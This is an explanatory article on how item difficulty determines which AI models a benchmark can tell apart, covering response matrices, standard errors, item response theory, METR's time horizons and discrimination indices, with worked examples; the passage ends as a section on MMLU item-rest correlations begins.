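# How item difficulty determines which AI models a benchmark can tell apart

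## What it means for a benchmark question to tell models apart

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. A question helps to compare two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Difficulty largely determines which models a question separates, with easy questions mostly separating weak models from each other and hard questions mostly separating strong ones.

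Testing specialists call a single question or task an item. An item can be anything from a multiple-choice question to a software bug that a coding agent has to fix. In the simplest case, a grader marks each item right or wrong. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and a ranking lists models in order of accuracy. The chance level is the accuracy that guessing alone would give, such as 25% on four-option questions.

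Guessing can score well when most items have the same answer. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduced IndiaFinBench, a 406-item benchmark on Indian financial regulation. In one of its tasks, the model has to decide whether two passages contradict each other, and the right answer is "No" for 53 of the 62 items. A program that always printed "No" would score 85.5%. Two of the twelve models Pall tested scored lower.

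Researchers also describe items that "discriminate", in the older sense of "distinguish". *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), for example, uses "item discrimination" to mean an item's ability to separate levels of capability. The term does not refer to the unfair treatment of people, also called discrimination, which AI researchers study separately.

### Reading a response matrix

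Behind every ranking lies a response matrix, the table of which model answered which item correctly. Here is an invented one.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0 |
| 2 (fairly easy) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 4 |
| 3 (medium) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 6 |
| 4 (fairly hard) | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 6 |
| 5 (hard) | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 4 |
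| 6 (very hard) | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 17% | |

Five models make ten pairs, and items 1 and 6 separate none of them. Item 2 separates only the four pairs that include E, and item 5 separates only the four that include A. Item 3 separates six pairs, because it puts A, B and C on one side and D and E on the other.

Little evidence separates neighbouring models in this ranking. A beats B only because of item 5, so dropping that item would leave them tied at the top, even with five items still in the test. Dropping item 2 would tie D and E at the bottom. A thousand items like 1 and 2 could identify E as the weakest model very reliably but would not separate the other four.

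In the table, any model that solves a hard item also solves every easier one, but in practice a strong model sometimes fails an item that a weaker one solves. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, accounts for this by predicting chances of success instead of certain success or failure. Two models that differ in accuracy must disagree on at least one item, but disagreements can cancel out. If B had failed item 2, for example, B and C would each have three right answers, even though only B solved item 4 and only C solved item 2.

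This gives an exact expression for the gap between any two models on the same items:

gap in accuracy = (items only the first model solves − items only the second solves) ÷ all items

Items on which the models agree count only in the denominator of the gap between their scores, so they make the gap look smaller without favouring either model. McNemar's test, the standard statistical test for this situation, leaves them out. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods attempt the same 20 items. Both succeed on 7, both fail on 4, one method alone succeeds on 8, and the other alone succeeds on 1. The gap is 7 out of 20, or 35 points, but the test uses only the split of 8 to 1. If each of those nine items were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided would turn up about 4% of the time. Adding 1,980 items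 on which the two methods agree would shrink the gap to 0.35 points but leave the 4% unchanged.

Pall counted how many items in IndiaFinBench separate any of its twelve models. An item that k models solve separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. That is 36 pairs if six models solve it, 11 if only one model solves it or only one fails, and none if all twelve solve it or all fail. All twelve models solved 143 of the 406 items and no model solved 5 others, so 148 items, more than a third of the benchmark, had no effect on any comparison. The 134 items that between four and nine models solved, a third of the benchmark, accounted for 69% of all the separations.

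Models with nearly equal scores can still answer many questions differently. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports how often pairs of models disagreed on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 12,032 questions across 14 academic disciplines. The rate ranged from 16% to 76% depending on the pair, and was substantial even for pairs with very close accuracy. These rates overstate how often a question can separate two models, because models that choose different wrong options get the same score under right-or-wrong scoring.

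Accuracy scores alone do not show any of this, and evaluators routinely discard the matrix after computing the averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing it should become the norm, and presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

A tick in the matrix also depends on how the answer was graded, so the grading rule partly determines which items separate which models. Pall scored the same answers by strict text matching and then by a separate AI model acting as judge, and the two rankings showed no positive relationship. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, ranked last of twelve under text matching but tied for seventh under the judge.

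### When a gap is only noise

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. With a different sample of the same kind, every model's score would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √( s(1 − s) ÷ n )

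where s is the model's accuracy and n is the number of items. Miller's example is a fictional model that scores 65.5% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with 5,000 questions. Then 0.655 × 0.345 is about 0.226, dividing by 5,000 and taking the square root gives 0.0067, and the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 64.2% to 66.8%. On a benchmark of 100 items the same score would carry a standard error of almost 5 points. IndiaFinBench falls between those sizes: its top score under text matching, 89.7%, has a 95% interval from 86.3% to 92.3%, which already contains no other model's score but comes close to the runner-up's 85.5%.

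Comparing two models requires the standard error of the gap between their scores, which depends on how often the models disagree. Miller's second fictional model scores 63.0% on MATH, 2.5 points below the first. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives an interval for the gap of about 0.6 to 4.4 points. But both models answered the same questions, and the same ones tend to be hard for both, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.50 between the two models' item scores, which narrows the interval to between 1.2 and 3.8 points. That correlation implies that the models disagree on about 1,150 of the 5,000 questions, with only the better model correct on roughly 640 and only the other correct on 515, and this difference of about 125 questions accounts for the entire 2.5-point gap.

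*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends comparing models item by item, since this requires nothing extra. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the item-by-item comparison typically needed less than half as many items as the method that ignores the pairing.

Even so, many published rankings rest on gaps that their benchmarks are too small to support. Kotawala compared each neighbouring pair among the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro. For four of the nine pairs, the benchmark had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size four times out of five at the conventional 5% significance level. Testing only whether the gaps are statistically significant is less strict, but it gives a similar result. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' scores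 on MMLU, the older test that MMLU-Pro extends, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

One of Kotawala's cases shows how few items in a large benchmark can help tell two models apart. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. This difference is just significant at the 5% level under one version of McNemar's test and just misses significance under another. Those results imply that the models disagreed on only about 550 items, split roughly 300 to 250, and that the other 9,500 contributed nothing to the comparison.

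A gap between two models' scores that is smaller than its noise gives no reason to rank one model above the other. The models may still differ, and a bigger benchmark, or one with more items on which they perform differently, might well separate them.

The simple formula can also understate the noise. Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Many models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items, Miller shows that this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance in the score, and that asking every question four times would halve the total variance. AI judges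 add further errors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports two applications in which ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for choices such as the judge model and the wording of its prompt.

### Ranking models, tracking progress and checking skills

People use benchmarks to rank models, measure progress over time and check that a model has a skill it needs. An item that separates no models is useless for ranking, but it may still be useful for one of the other two purposes.

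Ranking is arguably what benchmarks do best. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that models' accuracies change even between similar datasets, but their order held up remarkably well in the image-recognition benchmarks of the 2010s. Miller similarly argues that a language model's score usually means little unless it is compared with other models' scores. However, Hardt thinks rankings have become less stable. On benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the top models, which is awkward for anyone who wants to compare small and frontier models in one table.

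Measuring progress also requires items that separate models, in this case today's models from next year's. Item 6 in the invented table is useless for ranking the five models, but it could become the most useful item if a successor to model A solves it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advises developers to begin a test of new capabilities with tasks the agent mostly fails, so that there is room to improve. It cites SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where scores rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. Eventually a benchmark becomes saturated, which means the best models score so close to the maximum that nobody can reliably tell them apart.

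A test for a required skill doesn't need to tell models apart. A driving test, for example, checks that someone can drive, and it would be no worse if every candidate passed. Anthropic recommends that developers keep regression suites, which are sets of tasks an agent already handles, and run them continuously. The pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means that a change has broken something. Once an agent has mastered a capability test, the test can "graduate" into the regression suite. Similarly, a plainly dangerous request that every model refuses doesn't help rank them, but it is still worth keeping as a safety check.

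For easy items of this kind, the standard error formula breaks down because accuracy is close to 100%. At 100% it gives a standard error of zero, as if a perfect score on 20 items proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals built on this formula are too narrow for small benchmarks generally. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend replacements such as the Wilson interval, which still gives reasonable results near 0% and 100%. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A model would have to pass about 380 items without a failure to raise the lower end to 99%.

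## Item difficulty: hard for whom, and on what scale

In the previous section's invented table, items are easy or hard according to how many of the five models solved them. Researchers also measure difficulty by estimating an item's position on a scale of ability from the whole response matrix, asking human experts to rate the item, or using a proxy from outside the test, such as the time a skilled person needs. These measures often disagree, and hard items separate strong models only when the items are hard for the models. For example, a question that most professors get wrong but every model answers correctly does not separate any models.

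### Proportion correct and the ability scale

Proportion correct, written p, is the share of tested models that answer an item correctly, so a high p means an easy item. Anyone with the response matrix can compute p.

However, p depends on which models were tested as much as on the item. Item 4 in the invented table has a p of 40% because two of the five models solve it. Its p would be 67% if only the three best models were tested, and 20% if five more models were added to the original five and all failed it. Nearly every current model may solve an item that counted as hard two years ago because few models solved it then.

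Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate an item's difficulty from the ability of the pool of models that answered it. It gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, a model one unit above has 73%, and a model one unit below has 27%. Calibration means estimating the items' difficulties from a pool's answers.

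Suppose two items have difficulties of 0 and 1. A pool of weak models, each with an ability of −1, would solve them 27% and 12% of the time. A pool of strong models, each with an ability of +1, would solve them 73% and 50% of the time. The values of p differ greatly between the pools, but in both, the odds of solving the easier item are about 2.7 times the odds of solving the harder one. That ratio corresponds to a distance of one unit, so either pool would give the same distance between the items.

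Calibration determines only the distances between abilities and difficulties. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted chances unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. Two teams that calibrate the same item on different pools will usually report different difficulties for it until someone aligns their scales.

An item's difficulty stays fixed across pools of AI models only if the statistical model fits, and the Rasch model makes the strong assumption that the relative difficulty of items is the same for every AI model. If a new training method made AI models much better at arithmetic but no better at recalling obscure facts, the arithmetic items would become easier relative to the factual ones, and no single set of difficulties would describe both generations. The Rasch model may therefore fit today's pool well but not next year's.

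When every model has answered every item, the Rasch model ranks the items exactly as p does, because the only thing about an item that affects its estimate is how many models solved it. The Rasch model improves on p in how it spaces the items and handles missing responses. If only strong models attempted an item, its p will be misleadingly high, whereas a Rasch calibration accounts for which models attempted it.

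### How model difficulty compares with human difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) calibrated item difficulty this way on an unusually large scale in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They took existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and fitted a separate Rasch model to each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Items | Models |
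|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 5,611 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 5,250 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 5,870 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic disciplines | 12,032 | 4,359 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | 756 | 4,433 |

They then sorted each dataset by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins. To check whether the difficulty order held for other models, they tested models from the Qwen3 family, which they had not used in the calibration. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest. This is good evidence that the order carries over to new models of a broadly similar kind, but weaker evidence that it carries over to the frontier models of late 2026. Kordi and colleagues warn that changes in models' capabilities could shift the difficulty of each task.

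They compared these difficulties with several measures that researchers had used as proxies for human difficulty. Some came from people's judgements, such as the question's school grade, an expert's rating of it as easy, medium or hard, and the type of thinking it requires. Others were simple features of the item, such as the length of the question or answer and the number of reasoning steps in the solution. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other.

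Most of the correlations with difficulty were close to zero. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was reliable across benchmarks, since the correlation was −0.08 for reasoning steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro. In ARC, which had the widest set of human judgements, all the correlations were positive but weak.

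Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. The evidence is suggestive, but none of the measures of human difficulty records how often people fail an item. Answer length is a poor guide to difficulty for anyone, and a three-level expert rating is too coarse to correlate strongly with a fine scale, even if the experts are right. Still, the results show that benchmark makers can't use labels like these to predict which models an item will separate.

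Kordi and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether training on items of one difficulty helps with items of another. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, and models sometimes did worse on distant bins than before training. So items close together on the scale seem to share more than similar success rates. But training on ARC hardly helped at any distance, and training on GSM8K helped the Qwen models much more than the Llama ones.

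Kordi and colleagues found that training on hard items often didn't improve performance on easy ones. They infer that a good score on a very hard benchmark doesn't establish that a model can do easy tasks. Their experiments used small models and narrow training sets, so they don't show how often a frontier model fails this way, but they give a reason to test easy items instead of assuming the model will get them right.

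### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the best-known measure of AI progress that takes its difficulties from outside the response matrix. METR gives models a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the time a skilled person needs for each task as its difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. It does not measure how long the model works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

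To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

ln( P ÷ (1 − P) ) = a × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here P is the AI model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the AI model's horizon, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%. This is an item response model that uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon as the AI model's ability. METR's original version gives each AI model its own slope.

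A typical slope is about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would have a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its chance would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

Human time is a useful measure of difficulty because it doesn't change when a new model joins the pool, and because people who have never heard of an ability scale can understand "two hours of a programmer's work". But it may not match how hard a task is for models. In its comparison of domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too weakly for a horizon to mean much.

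Even on METR's own tasks, the time people need doesn't account for much of what makes a task hard for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured difficulty completely, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds on each of these tasks.

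Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of 228 tasks from METR's data on 26 AI models, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks take humans. Longer tasks were generally harder for the models, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. The true relationship between difficulty and human time may be somewhat looser than it looks, because the difficulty estimates start from an expectation that depends on human time.

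Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of the models' abilities, after rescaling, were almost identical to the horizons from METR's approach. METR's chart thus seems to show the models' relative abilities on these tasks accurately, though the conversion into minutes and hours is less reliable.

The human times are uncertain too. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. These people start each task with little context, as a new hire would, and someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

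ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much errors in the human times affect the time horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, the time it takes the longest horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as well.

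The main practical difficulty is now having too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, even the larger set was barely enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contained few very long tasks and that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

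In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Much of that research calls for judgement, and no program can check whether a research plan is good.

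The update therefore includes some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 do better on evaluation design, where METR rates them "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The problem arises before anyone can estimate difficulty, because the response matrix depends on a contestable judgement about what counts as success.

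Cotra raises a different doubt about very long tasks. A test of 100 elementary sums may take a child most of an hour, but it consists of 100 separate tasks of 30 seconds each. METR excludes obvious bundles like this, but Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months are also collections of shorter tasks. If so, as projects got larger, the human time they required would grow much faster than their difficulty for a well-organised team of AI agents. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the time a large team of people would need instead.

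### Items that no model solves

An item that none of the tested models solves has a p of zero, whether it is slightly too hard for the best model or far too hard. Item response theory can't be used to distinguish these cases, because every model fails the item in both.

Suppose five models with abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 all fail an item. Under the Rasch model, the chance of this result depends on the item's difficulty as follows.

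| Difficulty of the item | Chance that all five models fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 5% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

Five failures would be surprising if the item's difficulty were below about 0.7, so the results give a rough lower bound. They give no upper bound, because the fit keeps improving as the assumed difficulty rises toward infinity. The lower bound is well below the best model's ability of 2 because even that model could fail an item of difficulty 0.7 by bad luck.

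Running each model several times raises the bound, but less than it would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a METR task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. A sixth failure after five others therefore adds little information.

Many calibration programs avoid infinite values by starting from a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before any answers come in. Kordi and colleagues used a method of this type. The prior makes the estimates finite, but it gives all the unsolved items the same difficulty if the same models attempted them. Ranking those items requires information other than the answers. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, for example, the starting assumption depends partly on human time, so a 20-hour task that no model solved can receive a different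 difficulty from a 4-hour task that no model solved. This difference is only as reliable as the link between time and difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to assume in advance that the link keeps its present form on longer tasks. Some items may also be unsolved because the answer key is wrong rather than because they are hard.

Testing a stronger model can reveal differences in difficulty between items that no earlier model solved. If two such items have true difficulties of 3 and 7, the five models above would probably fail both. A later model with an ability of 5 would have an 88% chance of solving the first and a 12% chance of solving the second.

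GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes on METR's tasks, which at the typical slope implies a less than 2% chance of success on any task longer than eight hours. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks of that length when Cotra wrote in March 2026, and GPT-4 would probably have failed them all. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably, ten some of the time, and five never, so its results can't show which of those five is the hardest.

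## Discrimination indices and their dependence on the models tested

An item of suitable difficulty can still fail to separate strong models from weak ones, for example because its wording is so vague that success is mostly luck. Test developers check for this with a discrimination index, a statistic that measures how strongly success on one item is associated with success on the rest of the test. The two most common indices require only the response matrix, but both depend heavily on the item's difficulty and the pool of models tested, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the item is bad.

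### Two common indices

The simpler index compares the best models in the pool with the worst. The evaluator ranks the models by total score and takes the top and bottom 27%. The index is the share of the top group that solved the item minus the share of the bottom group that solved it. It equals 1 if the whole top group succeeds and the whole bottom group fails, 0 if both groups succeed equally often, and is negative if the bottom group does better. Tristan Lopez (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, traces the 27% figure to a 1939 article by T. L. Kelley.

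The item-rest correlation uses every model instead of only the two extreme groups. It is the ordinary correlation between a model's result on the item, 0 or 1, and its rest score, the number of other items it solved. For right-or-wrong items it equals

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √( p(1 − p) )

where M₁ is the average rest score of the models that solved the item, M₀ is the average for those that failed it, s is the standard deviation of all the rest scores, and p is the proportion correct. The rest score leaves the item out because every item correlates with a total that includes it. If models answered six unrelated, equally difficult items by pure luck, each item would still correlate at about 0.41 with the total. With thousands of items this effect is negligible.

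Here are ten invented models and their answers to three items.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved out of 100 other items | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Item X | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| Item Y | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Item Z | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |

With ten models, 27% rounds to three per group. All of the top three solve item X and none of the bottom three do, so its index is 1. The models that solve it average 73 on the other items, and the rest average 27. The standard deviation is 28.7, so the correlation is 46 ÷ 28.7 × 0.5, or 0.80. If E rather than F had solved the item, the correlation would be 0.87, but the index would still be 1 because it ignores the four models in the middle.

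Success on item Z is unrelated to success elsewhere. Its index is 0 because one model in each group solves it, and its correlation is 0 because solvers and non-solvers both average 50.

Item Y has an index of 0.33 and a correlation of 0.52, both well below item X's values. But only the best model solves item Y, so the item agrees with the overall ranking as well as any item with a single solver can.

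### How difficulty caps the indices

Item Y scores poorly because few models solve it, which limits how high the index can go. Tristan Lopez gives the maximum as p ÷ 0.27 when fewer than 27% of the models solve the item, 1 when between 27% and 73% do, and (1 − p) ÷ 0.27 when more than 73% do, where p is the proportion that solve it.

Suppose that only the ten best models in a pool of 100 solve an item. The top group has 27 members, so 10 of the 27 succeed and the index is 0.37. This is the highest index possible for an item that 10% of the pool solves, even though the item identifies the best tenth perfectly. The item-rest correlation also has a maximum, which depends on the distribution of the rest scores. The last column below assumes a normal distribution.

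| Proportion correct | Highest possible index | Highest possible item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.04 | 0.27 |

Now suppose the evaluator drops the 80 weakest models and recomputes the index from the same answers to the same item. Half of the remaining 20 models solve it. The top and bottom 27% are now about five models each. The top five all succeed and the bottom five all fail, so the index rises from 0.37 to 1. In a pool of only the 90 models that fail the item, the index is 0.

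One remedy is to divide the index by the highest value it could have taken. *Discriminative Item Analysis*, a guide from Cal State East Bay's testing office, calls this ratio "discriminating efficiency". The item that the ten best models solve scores 1, but so does an item that any ten of the top 27 models solve. An item with one solver also scores 1 if that model is in the top group, which would happen 27% of the time if the solver were picked at random. The ratio removes the penalty for difficulty, but a very hard item still has too few solvers to give more than a little evidence of how well it discriminates.

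The discrimination index depends on the spread of ability in the pool as well as the average. This is true even under the Rasch model from the previous section, where every item has the same slope, meaning that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability. If the average model has an even chance on an item, the expected index is about 0.79 when abilities have a standard deviation of 2 units, but only about 0.29 when the standard deviation is half a unit. Tristan Lopez concludes that index values describe the people who took the test, not the items.

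Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, likewise note that correlations tend to be higher in groups of mixed ability than in groups of similar ability. They add that test developers often prefer the biserial correlation because it changes less from group to group. They also advise computing item statistics on a sample that resembles the people the test is for. A test for awarding scholarships, for instance, needs items that most of the population would find quite hard.

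Someone who wants to rank frontier models should compute the indices on frontier models, because including small models will make many items look better at separating frontier models than they are. But there are few frontier models at any one time. With 20 models, the top and bottom groups have five members each, so a single changed answer moves the index by 0.2.

### Counting the pairs an item separates

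Counting pairs, as the first section did for twelve models, shows how difficulty alone affects how many pairs of models an item can tell apart. An item that k of N models solve separates k × (N − k) pairs, which is largest when half the models solve it. A pool of 100 models has 4,950 pairs. An item separates 2,500 of them if 50 models solve it, 900 if 10 do, and 99 if only 1 does.

The count of separated pairs is the same whether the better or the worse model solves the item. Item Z separates 24 pairs, almost as many as item X's 25, although it is useless for ranking. The upper-minus-lower index does depend on which model succeeds. Suppose each group has n models, and U of the top group and L of the bottom group solve the item. Among the n² pairs with one model from each group, only the top model solves the item in U × (n − L) pairs, and only the bottom model does in L × (n − U). The difference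 is n × (U − L), which divided by n² gives the index, (U − L) ÷ n. Findley (1954), in *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics*, also used a mathematical derivation to defend the simple difference between the groups as a precise measure of an item's relative effectiveness.

Pall found that the average item in IndiaFinBench, the test of financial regulation described earlier, separates 22.9% of the pairs among twelve models. An item that six of the models solve separates 55%, the maximum possible. The harder of the benchmark's four tasks spread the models further apart.

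| Task | Average accuracy | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 67.2% | 35.9 points |
| Ordering events in time | 77.8% | 28.2 points |
| Interpreting regulations | 84.0% | 20.7 points |
| Detecting contradictions | 91.5% | 19.4 points |

Pair counting predicts this for a benchmark where all the averages are above 50%. But some of the spread comes from the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest numerical score, 48.9%, under strict text matching, but it ranks first overall when an AI judge grades the answers. Without that model, the numerical gap shrinks to 26.1 points, which is still the widest.

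*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks, using an index based on the score differences between all pairs of models. It classes a benchmark as strongly saturated if the index is below 0.05 and as strongly discriminating if it is around 0.20 to 0.30 or more. This index also falls when the pool contains only models of similar ability, so the same benchmark can count as saturated for one group of models and strongly discriminating for another.

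### Why the items with the best indices are not enough

In the first section's invented matrix, every model solved all items up to its own level and none beyond it. Psychologists call this a Guttman pattern, after the social scientist Louis Guttman. Each item in such a pattern divides the ranking at one point, with the models that solved it above and the models that failed it below.

An evaluator would need the following nine items to rank the ten models A to J. As before, the correlations use the models' scores on the 100 other items.

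| Models that solve the item | Neighbours it separates | Pairs separated | Index | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | 9 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| A to B | B and C | 16 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| A to C | C and D | 21 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A to D | D and E | 24 | 1 | 0.85 |
| A to E | E and F | 25 | 1 | 0.87 |
| A to F | F and G | 24 | 1 | 0.85 |
| A to G | G and H | 21 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A to H | H and I | 16 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
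| A to I | I and J | 9 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Only the first item separates A from B, so no combination of the others can replace it. In general, ranking N models takes N − 1 items of different difficulty. Nine items like the one in the middle row, which has the best correlation, would produce a five-way tie at the top and another at the bottom. Keeping all five items with an index of 1 would separate more models, but A, B and C would still tie for first. Discarding every item with a low index would therefore remove the ones that rank the best models.

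Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, produced this effect with real items. They collected twelve models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and estimated each item's slope, which they call discriminability. Eight of the models were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and four were much weaker, such as Gemma-2B. When they kept only the 1,000 items with the highest discriminability, the scores of all twelve models varied widely, but the eight strong models scored almost identically, with a variance that rounds to zero.

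They then chose 1,000 items by their information, meaning how precisely an item measures ability at a given point on the scale. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from two public sites where people vote on models' answers. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Among the strong models, tau rose from 0.24 with all the items to 0.90 with the 1,000 chosen ones. These values fit a comparison of seven models, in which the full set orders 13 of the 21 pairs as the voters do and the chosen items order 20. Seven models is a small sample, and voters may value things that the benchmarks don't test. But the finding that the most "discriminating" items fail to separate the strong models doesn't depend on the voters.

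Nine items would be enough to separate ten models only if the answers formed a Guttman pattern, in which the stronger of two models solves everything the weaker one does. Disagreements between two models would then never cancel out, and the average gap between their scores would equal the average share of model pairs that an item separates. In IndiaFinBench that share is 22.9%, but the scores that Pall reports under text matching differ by only 5.3 points on average. This means that an average pair of models disagrees on about 93 of the 406 items, and that the higher-scoring model solves 57 of them and the other solves 36. A benchmark therefore needs many items near each boundary to distinguish such a surplus from chance.

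### Item-rest correlations on MMLU and MMLU-Pro

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports item-rest correlations for 567 items from MMLU, computed across 66 models from before November 2023, and for 1,000 items from the harder MMLU-Pro, computed across 72 models from after June 2024.

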